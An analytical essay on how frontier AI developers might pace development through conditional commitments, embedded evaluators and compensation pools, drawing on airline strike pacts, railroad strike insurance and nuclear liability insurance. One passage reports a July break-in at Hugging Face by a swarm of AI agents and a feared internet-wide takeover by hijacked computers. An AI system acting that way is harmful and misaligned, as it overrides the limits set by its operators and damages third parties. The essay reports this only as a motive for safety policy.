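AI companies' published promises are looser than these contracts. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

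The rival only has to be safety-conscious and close to building AGI, and doesn't have to promise anything in return. This could ease the pressure on the leader to rush, since one competitor would be helping it instead. But the charter doesn't specify who judges whether a rival meets these conditions. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself, at a time when it had the most to lose by stopping.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) omits the clause but does not repeal the charter. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't say who would stop or when.

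Other clauses let a company lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic had one until it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

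A reasonable argument for such clauses is that strong safeguards on one model achieve less if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere without them. But if every developer has a clause like this, the least careful release can set the standard for all of them. Once one company relaxes its safeguards in response to a careless rival, the next can cite both companies to justify relaxing its own.

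Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has a condition that works in the opposite direction. The paper is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had systems for verifying that others had really stopped or slowed, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The company's Anthropic Institute would help build those systems.

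Lawfare points out that this is a remarkable statement for a market leader to publish, because it concerns the company's most lucrative products. It was also fairly safe to publish, because "expect" is weaker than "commit" and Anthropic named no rivals, date or length for a pause. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only a week earlier, and said that developers preparing to go public were unlikely to agree on a pause.

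Two companies could both make this promise and keep it, yet never slow down, because each would be waiting for the other to go first. The five-step form avoids this by making the duties depend on signatures. Each company can see that the others have signed before any of them has given anything up.

| Promise | Condition | What the company then does | Effect on the common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
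| OpenAI's charter | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stops competing and helps | Raises it if the rival really is careful |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | A rival is passing a danger threshold without equivalent measures | May lower its protections | Lowers it |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements | Lowers it |
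| Anthropic's June 2026 statement | Rivals verifiably slow down | Expects to slow down or pause | Raises it once somebody starts |

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic's June condition could not be met without some way to verify what other companies were doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, makes verification the first of three steps.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that spending an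 extra year or two on making models safer, before AI reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposes a pacing agreement, under which frontier developers would limit how fast they develop capabilities. Governments would be involved from the second step on. He does not propose halting training.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent.
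- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

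The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Evaluators cost money and see confidential information, but they don't by themselves delay a model, so a company can accept them without falling far behind even if its rivals don't. Slowing down would set a company back more against its rivals, and Amodei left that to the steps that depend on other companies and governments.

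### Who matched what

Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the plan's direction, according to an Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in September that Altman had also pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Backing the plan's direction commits a company to much less than letting in an evaluator does, and nobody had yet written the terms needed for a shared speed limit.

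The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three largest developers began their discussions before Amodei's essay. On 16 September, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had confirmed at a Washington briefing that the companies had been working together for several weeks.

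The Information's later report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, describes a plan by the three companies to create a standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A standards body could take the first step in a conditional commitment by setting the terms. But it could also limit its standards to testing methods and leave out the speed of development.

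Separately, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. SpaceX is on the list because it now owns Musk's AI business. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

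Like a conditional commitment, the accord has shared starting dates, and it includes more members than the private talks. But its milestones only concern monitoring, and none of them limits how fast a company may develop its models.

In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Anthropic's leader, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House accord recommended similar steps. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and he now asked for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

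Amodei's proposed law would include a speed limit. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait and set capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching improvements in safety. He described Anthropic's own voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals can't yet rely on them.

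Altman and Greg Brockman preferred an agreement among developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to the same.

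That is close to an invitation to sign. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the two left open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, and what would happen to any that didn't. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### A developer that does not sign

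The most common objection to pacing is that Chinese developers would carry on. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Donald Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic wrote in June that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control.

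One reply is that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they partly depend on American progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers would have less capable American models to distill (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* roughly estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely.

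The effect then depends on how the American companies slow down. If they finished their models as fast as before but held each one back for another six months of testing, Chinese developers would get each new model to learn from about six months later. ChinaTalk concludes that the gap would probably stay the same and might widen. Capabilities inside the companies would still grow as fast as before, so this would not be pacing in the strict sense. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, would slow that growth, and the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

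Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers. He considers how the argument might fail, for example if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if export controls on chips broke down.

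These are good reasons to think that American companies could slow down for several months without China signing an agreement, but weaker reasons to think they could do so for years. A Chinese developer that had nearly caught up would gain less by following, so its progress would slow, but by then most of the American lead would be gone.

An agreement could leave Chinese developers out of the threshold for taking effect, and release all signatories if a Chinese developer came within, say, three months of the frontier. Members would know in advance how much ground they could lose. But they would need a trusted estimate of the Chinese developer's progress, and a member that wanted to leave early would have a reason to exaggerate that progress.

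### Disputes over whether the condition is met

Even when companies are willing to slow down, someone has to decide whether their rivals have done so. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it.

The pauses of 2026 show how hard it is to decide whether a pause counts. In its June statement, Anthropic named nobody to rule on whether a pause like OpenAI's in September was enough. During its own six-week delay, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research that would make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A rival could reasonably call that delay either a slowdown or a change of schedule.

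OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, as a common measure to be combined with other evaluations. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a shared measure of capability. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

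Some conditions are easier to check than others. An evaluator inside a company can see when a training run started, or whether engineers used a new model during a 60-day wait. Deciding whether safety has kept up with capability takes far more judgement. Even Amodei's waiting period requires someone to decide which models are "much more capable" than their predecessors.

The release clause makes an impartial ruling on cheating more important. If each company may decide for itself that a rival has cheated, a company that regrets signing can leave whenever it finds something suspicious. Embedded evaluators could prevent this if all members accepted their findings. But each evaluator can report only on the company they work in, so somebody would still have to compare the reports.

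### Protection for the leaders

Critics also object that the leaders would use a common standard to protect their position. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules would strangle new companies. It also questions the evaluators' independence and reports that Anthropic will pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

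Amodei answers that his law would apply only to frontier companies. That protects a start-up that makes small custom models, which was Sacks's example, but a company that wants to reach the frontier would still have to meet the rules when it got there. The law would also not cover smaller models, and Axios notes that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

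Whether an agreement protects the leaders depends largely on what it limits. Audits and evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic, but a speed limit that applies only at the frontier holds back the leaders while other companies catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement among competitors to slow down also raises antitrust problems.

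This objection applies more strongly to the planned standards body than to Amodei's law, because three of the largest developers would write the rules and no government could overrule them. They could partly answer the critics by admitting any developer on the same terms, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and giving smaller companies and outsiders a vote on the standards.

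## Funds that pass rivals' gains to the company that stopped

From 1958 to 1978, American airlines ran a pool much like the one in the two-company model. When a strike grounded a member of their Mutual Aid Pact, the members still flying paid it the profit they made from its passengers. American railroads took out similar strike insurance in 1959. Both schemes protected employers in labour disputes and had nothing to do with safety. But the airlines' pact is the closest tested design for a windfall payment, because its members had to work out what they had gained from another member's stoppage and pay that amount.

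### How the airlines' pact worked

An airline cannot store its empty seats and sell them after a strike. *Airline Experience under the Railway Labor Act* (Cimini, 1971) points out that passengers fly with a competitor or travel some other way, so the revenue may be lost for good. Unions took advantage of this by "whipsawing", or striking one airline at a time. In the autumn of 1958, the Machinists' union shut down Capital Airlines over a demand for another 42 cents an hour. *Time* reported that the union had also threatened Trans World Airlines (TWA) and Eastern. Capital, TWA and Eastern then joined American, Pan American and United in promising to support any of the six that a strike shut down.

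Each member that kept flying owed the strikebound one a windfall payment:

windfall payment = extra revenue because of the strike − added cost of carrying the extra passengers

Under the pact, an airline that took in $1 million in extra fares during a competitor's strike and spent $400,000 on extra flights would have owed the struck airline $600,000. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the pact in *Air Line Pilots Association International v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1974). The judges saw no added burden in these payments, because an airline gave up only profit it could not have expected without the strike.

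At first, a struck airline could claim only if the strike was unlawful or the union was holding out for more than an emergency board had recommended. The Railway Labor Act, which governs labour disputes on American railroads and airlines, requires mediation before a strike and lets the president appoint an emergency board to investigate and recommend terms. An outside body therefore had a say in which stoppages qualified for payment.

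In March 1960 the members extended the pact to strikes for which there was no emergency board, as long as the airline had complied with the Act. Disputes at small airlines seldom justified a board, so the change gave those airlines a reason to join, and Braniff, Continental, National and Northwest did so within weeks. A 1962 amendment added strikes in which a board had made no specific recommendation. According to *Labor Policy and the Airlines' Mutual Aid Pact*, a 1975 law review comment, the pact eventually covered every strike except those in which the airline had acted illegally or had refused to settle on the board's terms or cheaper ones.

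The 1962 amendment also guaranteed a struck airline at least a quarter of its normal operating expenses for the grounded flights. If the windfall payments came to less than that, the other members made up the difference from their own earnings, in proportion to their revenue, so the pact was now partly insurance. In 1969 the members made the guarantee much more generous.

| Amendment | Guaranteed share of the grounded operations' normal expenses | Most that a member had to add in a year |
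|---|---|---|
| 1958 (original pact) | None; windfall payments only | Nothing |
| 1962 | 25% | 0.5% of its previous year's revenue |
| 1969 | 50% for the first 14 days, falling in stages to 35% after four weeks | 1% of its previous year's revenue |

The airlines needed approval from the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated fares and routes. Its approval also exempted them from antitrust law. When the CAB approved the pact in May 1959, it struck out a clause under which a grounded airline would have steered its passengers to other members. Time reported that the CAB wanted passengers routed to all available airlines. Airlines outside the pact could therefore win some of those passengers and keep the whole profit. Delta and Northeast stayed outside for most of the 1960s.

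### Who paid and who collected

According to Cimini, members had used the pact 19 times by August 1969. Time reported that the airline that had benefited most was Northwest. Strikes had shut it down about one day in ten since 1960, and during one strike it received enough from the other members to make a profit.

United paid in the most. Its working capital fell from $46.0 million at the end of 1968 to $17.5 million two years later. United estimated that without the pact it would have had $47.2 million, which puts the cost of membership at nearly $30 million.

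National's history looks like adverse selection. It left the pact in 1961 and rejoined in November 1969, just as the members were doubling the guarantee. During the four-month strike that followed, National flew nothing and still reported a net income of $810,000. National may not have expected that strike, but an airline that did expect one had a strong incentive to join first, because members paid according to their revenue and not their risk of a strike.

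A pool can also run short of payers when several members stop at once. In July 1966, one strike grounded Eastern, Northwest, TWA and United for 43 days. The members still flying presumably carried more passengers and owed larger windfall payments, but the cap limited how much they had to add from their own earnings.

### Whether the pact lengthened strikes

Unions objected that an airline with income during a strike had less reason to settle. *Labor Policy and the Airlines' Mutual Aid Pact* reproduces the figures they used as evidence, which came from a CAB hearing on strikes after the 1969 amendment.

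| Airline | Length of strike | Operations that continued | Result, including pact payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | Five months | 29% | $17.9 million profit before tax |
| National | Four months | None | $810,000 net income |
| Mohawk | Three months | None | $29,000 profit |
| TWA | Two days | 25% | $879,000 net loss |

TWA estimated that it would have lost $1,687,000 over those two days without a strike, so the strike roughly halved its loss. This is the most troubling result for anyone designing a compensation pool, because any member that expected to lose money could have been better off grounded.

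The CAB replied that a profit during a strike proved little, because the airline would normally have earned more. It also counted losses after the strike, such as the cost of starting up again, lack of advance bookings and passengers who never came back. By that calculation, a struck airline still had a strong reason to settle. But the estimates came from the airlines, and the CAB accepted them as reasonable. The D.C. Circuit wished the CAB had addressed the difficulty of estimating such losses, but accepted its judgement.

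The CAB's administrative law judge had reviewed the same record and refused to allow the larger guarantee. He agreed that the record did not show any airline starting or prolonging a strike because of the higher payments, but he saw a substantial danger of longer and more frequent strikes. The CAB thought the danger was small because few negotiations had ended in strikes between 1968 and 1971. That is weak evidence because a count of strikes does not show how long they lasted, and because the pact was in force throughout those years, which left no period without it for comparison.

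Until August 1969, the longest strike in Cimini's record of claims was Eastern's in 1962, which lasted 82 days. After the members raised the guarantee, the strikes at Mohawk, National and Northwest all lasted nearly that long or longer. This fits the unions' complaint, although their lawyers had picked those cases to support it.

Unterberger and Koziara (1980), in *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance*, compiled the member airlines' payments and strikes for all twenty years of the pact. They concluded that it appeared to have brought higher costs and benefits and "longer strikes, but little else". The pact may not have caused the longer strikes, because airlines that expected long strikes also had the most to gain from membership.

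If the pact had helped airlines win their disputes, it should have held down wages. In *Does strike insurance matter?*, Crémieux (1996) found no significant effect on the earnings of flight attendants or mechanics, and a 3% fall for pilots that was barely statistically significant. If both studies are right, the airlines paid to hold out longer and gained very little from it.

The pact probably prolonged some strikes after 1969, though nobody has a firm estimate of how much. Passengers suffered when an airline could afford to stay grounded, but some of the same effect would be welcome in a safety pool, which is meant to let a developer stay stopped for as long as its safety work takes. The danger is that the developer stays stopped for longer than that, at its rivals' expense.

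### The limits Congress set in 1978

The Airline Deregulation Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-504* (1978), cancelled every existing mutual aid agreement between airlines. The CAB could approve a new one only under these conditions:

- An airline could not receive more than 60% of its direct operating expenses for any period. These included interest but not depreciation.
- Members could not pay for losses in the first 30 days of a strike.
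- Payments could last no more than eight weeks.
- Members had to accept binding arbitration if the striking employees asked for it.

Most of the strikes in Cimini's record lasted less than 30 days and would have brought no payments. In a 120-day strike, payments could have covered 60% of direct operating expenses for 56 days, or about 28% of those expenses over the whole strike if they were steady. The arbitration rule gave the union a way to end a stoppage that the employer was content to continue.

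The limits are still law, but the U.S. Code's *Labor-Management Provisions* now apply them only to foreign air transportation, and the Secretary of Transportation has taken over approving agreements.

Most of these conditions would suit a safety pool. A cap below full compensation and a maximum duration would give a developer a reason to finish its safety work. The 30-day wait would screen out ordinary delays, but it would also exclude much of the delay seen so far. A halt as long as Anthropic's six-week delay would qualify for only 12 days of payment. Arbitration is harder to copy, because a developer that halts a release has no opposing party like a union. An independent evaluator could instead rule that the work is done and the payments should stop.

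### The railroads' strike insurance

The railroads used a simpler approach that didn't require measuring rivals' gains. Each railroad calculated its average daily fixed costs and deposited one day's worth with an insurance company in the Bahamas. A struck railroad received that sum each day of the strike. As the money ran down, the railroads still running made further deposits in proportion to their first ones. These were retrospective premiums, which members pay only after a loss.

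The policy covered costs that continued during a strike, such as property taxes, interest and pensions. It did not cover lost profits or the permanent loss of customers to other carriers. The main trigger for payment, which resembled the airlines' original one, was a strike that broke the Railway Labor Act or defied an emergency board's recommendations.

The Long Island Rail Road had deposited $50,000 when its trainmen shut it down in July 1960. They wanted a five-day week at their existing six-day pay, a demand that an emergency board had recommended they withdraw. The railroad collected $50,000 a day for 26 days, or $1.3 million. Its employees received about $1.1 million over the same period, mostly from a fund that the law required the railroads to finance.

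The union sued for roughly $3.4 million. It argued that the insurance broke labour, transport and antitrust law per se, meaning that judges should condemn it without considering how it had worked in practice. Its lawyers gave the example of a payout so large that a railroad would rather stay shut than run trains. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected the whole claim in *Kennedy v. the Long Island Rail Road Company* (1963). The judges would not condemn the plan for something it might do. They looked at the railroad's conduct and found that it had made several offers and agreed to arbitration. They also thought that whether a plan repaid only fixed costs or lost profits as well was relevant to an employer's good faith.

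The Second Circuit rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, protects competition in goods and services and does not regulate labour disputes. A safety pool could not easily use that argument, because it would pay companies to keep products off the market. California grocers later tested the argument's limits with a revenue-sharing agreement.

*Labor Policy and the Airlines' Mutual Aid Pact* criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on the *Kennedy* decision, since the airlines' payments were larger than the railroads' and covered more kinds of strike. The railroads' insurance plan also stopped all payments if half its members were on strike at once. It was much larger than the airlines' pool. Some 189 railroads supported it, so the Long Island's $50,000 a day would have cost each of the others an average of about $266. In a pool of three or four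 frontier developers, the loss from one long halt would fall on only two or three companies.

### A 60-day halt at a frontier developer

Suppose developer A is about to release a new model but halts the release for 60 days after a worrying test result. A, B and C belong to a pool, and D does not. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars for the 60 days. Serving a customer costs each developer 40% of the price.

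| | Expected sales | Actual sales | Extra sales | Added cost | Profit from A's halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 600 | −300 | – | – |
| B | 800 | 900 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 400 | 460 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| D | 200 | 240 | 40 | 16 | 24 |

A loses $300 million in sales but saves the $120 million it would have spent serving those customers, so its lost profit is $180 million. Under the airlines' original formula, B pays A $60 million and C pays A $36 million. A gets back $96 million, a little over half of its lost profit. D keeps its $24 million, and the rest of the gap comes from customers who bought nothing.

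A guarantee like the airlines' would increase A's payment. If A is spending $300 million on staff and reserved computing power for the delayed release, and the pool guarantees 40% of that, A should receive $120 million. B and C must therefore pay another $24 million. Split in proportion to their previous year's revenues of $4 billion and $2 billion, this comes to $16 million for B and $8 million for C, well below caps of 1% of revenue. A recovers two-thirds of its lost profit, a larger share than the careful company needed in the two-company model. B has now paid $76 million, more than the $60 million it gained from the halt, so it will want to be sure that the halt was necessary.

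### What the pool would have to measure

The largest payment in this example depends on a forecast that nobody can check. B owes $60 million because the auditors think it would have sold $800 million without A's halt. If B persuades them that it would have sold $850 million, or 6% more, its windfall payment drops by half. A fast-growing company could easily miss its own forecast by more than that.

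Airlines could trace a rival's gains more easily because the CAB set uniform fares for each class of service and decided which airlines could fly each route. If an airline's traffic jumped on a route it normally shared with a grounded competitor, there were few explanations besides the grounding. Frontier developers have no regulator that limits the possible causes of a jump in sales in this way.

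The developers could reduce disputes by filing sales forecasts with an auditor every quarter, before anyone knew which of them would stop. Each would still be tempted to forecast high, because a higher forecast makes its own later gains look smaller. Charging membership fees in proportion to forecast sales would make it expensive to inflate a forecast.

The pool must also define what counts as a halt. Northwest kept 29% of its operations going during its five-month strike and still collected payments. A developer could similarly withhold a model from the public while selling it to selected customers. The airlines solved this by basing the guarantee only on the operations that had shut down, and a safety pool could do the same for the customers or uses the developer gave up.

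Someone also has to decide whether the halt was justified. A union calls a strike, even if the employer has provoked it, but a developer calls its own halt and could use one to cover a commercial failure. The airline pact's original condition for payment, which relied on an emergency board, is a better starting point than its later ones. Payments could similarly depend on an independent evaluator confirming the danger, and on the developer having followed the pool's safety rules beforehand.

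That second condition causes trouble when the developer is at fault, as with OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in. Paying for such a pause would give the pool's members less reason to prevent breaches, but refusing to pay would give a developer that discovered its own mistake less reason to stop. One compromise would be to pay for the pause at a reduced rate.

### Why a technical lead is harder to repay

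The airlines' formula works best when the harm ends with the stoppage. A struck airline went back to the same routes with much the same aircraft. Even so, the CAB recognised that some passengers never returned, and the pact had no separate payment for that loss.

A frontier developer could lose far more after a halt than during it. Suppose A's 60-day halt also delays its next model, and A loses two percentage points of a $20 billion annual market for two years as a result. At the same 60% margin, A would lose $480 million in profit, compared with $180 million during the halt. B and C would have to compensate A out of profits they had not yet earned. By the time the loss appeared, all the developers would have released other models, and nobody could say with confidence how much of the loss the halt had caused.

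The formula fails completely when a company halts training, because at first rivals gain no customers and owe nothing. Yet the company may lose the most ground from this kind of halt, especially if rivals are using their newest models to speed up their own research. A company that halts a release loses less of its lead if it can keep using the unreleased model internally, but then development hardly slows.

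A developer that halts work can use the money to buy computing power and hire researchers, but it cannot recover the two months it lost. Rivals could restore its lead more directly by also waiting, which would turn the pool into a pacing agreement, or by sharing the technical advances they made during the halt. They would be reluctant to share those advances with a competitor. If they did, the halted developer would catch up faster, and the industry as a whole might slow down very little.

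### Owning a share of the rival

A shareholding in a rival can permanently serve some of the purposes of a compensation pool, without claims or auditors. If a company owns a fraction k of its rival and the rival gains G when the company stops, the company recovers k × G through dividends or the value of its shares.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is probably the largest such stake among AI companies. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article, puts it at roughly 27%. Microsoft also develops its own models. If it halted one and OpenAI's profit rose by $100 million as a result, Microsoft would recover about $27 million.

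In the two-company model, a company that stops racing while its rival continues loses 25, and the rival gains 35. A 27% stake in the rival would recover only about 9.5 of that loss. The stake would have to exceed 71% to make stopping worthwhile, and a stake that large would give the company control of its rival.

Smaller stakes are more useful for preserving existing caution. A company that starts racing against a careful rival gains 10, but the rival's earnings fall by 50, from 85 to 35. If the company owns at least 20% of the rival, its share of that loss cancels out its gain from racing. With a 27% stake, it would lose 13.5 on its shares to earn an extra 10.

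Microsoft's stake in OpenAI can compensate only Microsoft for lost customers. If OpenAI halts and its customers move to Microsoft's models, the stake pays OpenAI nothing, although it gives Microsoft less reason to take those customers. Each company would have to own part of the other for both to recover part of a loss.

Amazon and Alphabet have both invested in Anthropic, and Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, Amazon's stake added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet booked about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains on AI investments. The article argues that such holdings align the companies' incentives without any explicit agreement. The alignment is partial, because a small stake returns only a small part of a rival's gain.

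Outside investors can be better protected than the companies. In the example of the 60-day halt, A loses $180 million in profit while B, C and D gain a total of $120 million before any payments. An investor that owned the same percentage of all four would bear its share of a $60 million net loss, a third of what A loses. That investor would have much less reason to punish A for stopping, which matters to a developer that depends on its next funding round.

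Shares also compensate for a rival's technical lead better than a windfall payment does. If investors expect the rival to profit for years from another company's halt, its share price should rise at once, and a company that owns part of it benefits without having to prove what caused the gain. But a shareholder recovers the same fraction of the rival's gain whatever its cause. Shares that make a company less afraid of losing customers by stopping for safety therefore also make it less afraid of losing them by charging too much.

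## Mutual insurers and shared liability pools

A shared liability pool covers accidents but not lost customers, so it protects a careful company only indirectly. Because all members share the cost of any member's accident, each has a reason to police the others. The pool's rules can also give members the right to inspect each other, set standards and charge careless companies more.

A pool can reduce the competitive penalty for caution by adding a surcharge to the premium of any company that races. In the two-company model, the surcharge would have to be as large as the payment between rivals, which is at least 10 to keep two careful companies careful and more than 25 to make caution the better choice whatever the rival does. The pool wouldn't have to estimate lost sales, but it would have to know which companies are racing, which may be just as hard.

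### What American reactor owners owe each other

American nuclear power has run such a pool for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release they must waive most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures for one accident at a large reactor:

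| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cover | Private insurers, from premiums that owners pay every year | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares per reactor | $158.0 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Another 5%, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
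| Further relief | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

An accident that did $10 billion of damage would exceed the primary cover by $9.5 billion, so each owner would owe $100 million per reactor. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so an owner could take a little more than four years to pay. This limit keeps one accident from bankrupting the other owners, but it could also make the victims wait for compensation.

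The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make owners of large reactors join the retrospective plan. The standard policy in the online federal regulations (eCFR) comes with a bond to secure the payments. Reactors under 100 megawatts need only primary cover, and the federal government pays for damage above it, up to a total of $560 million.

Reactor owners have not yet had to pay retrospective premiums for any accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had $140 million of primary cover available when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for evacuated families. The larger part of the pool is therefore untested, and owners might resist paying for another company's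 accident.

The pool gives owners only a modest reason to police each other, because an owner pays about 1% of the damage above the primary cover for each reactor it owns. A careful owner also pays as much per reactor as the owner that had the accident. Most of the industry's mutual policing happens through two other bodies.

### An insurer with inspectors

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, meaning its customers own it. It covers damage to the reactors themselves. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require insurance for cleaning up a damaged site. The minimum coverage is currently $1.06 billion, and NEIL is the only company that provides it.

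Clark's *Errata* (2015), a letter to the NRC from the finance manager of the South Texas Project, includes the plant's NEIL policy for 2014. The plant paid a $4.785 million premium for up to $1.5 billion of cover per accident. If NEIL ran short of money, it could require the plant to pay up to ten times the premium, or $47.85 million, within 20 business days. If another member failed to pay its share, NEIL could ask the plant for more, up to the same maximum. NEIL had never made such a demand by March 2019, according to Captive International (2019). It tries to hold enough of its own money to pay for two accidents at the full limit, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Nuclear power insurer's ratings are affirmed* (2024).

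The policy gives NEIL considerable power over the plant:

- NEIL's inspectors may visit at any reasonable time.
- If they find a dangerous condition, NEIL may ask the owner to fix it or take the equipment out of service at once. If the owner refuses, NEIL may suspend the relevant cover.
- If the owner breaks one of NEIL's mandatory safety standards, NEIL may raise its premium or the part of each loss it has to bear.
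- If the NRC orders a reactor to shut down, NEIL may suspend its cover altogether.

An owner that disputes a decision can ask for a hearing before five employees of other members. Their opinion isn't binding, and if the dispute continues, it goes to arbitration.

The industry also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island. Its review teams, which include staff from other plants, examine how each member runs its reactors. The South Texas policy gave these reviews financial consequences. If the Institute put the plant in category five, its worst grade, the owner had seven days to tell NEIL and then had to pay an extra premium. If the Institute suspended the owner's membership and NEIL did not hear of it within five business days, the policy ended automatically. An owner without a NEIL policy would have no obvious place to buy the insurance that the NRC requires,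 so its peers' opinion could eventually affect whether its reactors ran.

The extra premium for a poor review applied only to plants with the worst grade, not to mediocre ones. NEIL's own standards allowed more gradual pressure.

There is little firm evidence that this arrangement made reactors safer. No American accident since 1979 has cost more than the primary cover, but none did before 1979 either, when the Institute did not exist. Severe accidents are too rare for a simple count to be good evidence. The NRC also inspected and regulated the same plants throughout, so it is hard to credit the Institute with any improvement. The nuclear case does show that competitors, or at least companies in the same business, will accept inspections by their peers and tie money to the results.

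NEIL's property policy excludes delay and loss of use, so a reactor owner needs a separate accidental outage policy for power it cannot produce after an accident. NEIL may pay extra to speed up a repair if this saves it more in outage payments. But an owner that shuts down an undamaged reactor as a precaution has had no accident, so it presumably could not claim, and this gap matters for a developer considering a pause. The property policy also excludes damage that results from a government order, apart from emergency measures to stop existing damage from spreading.

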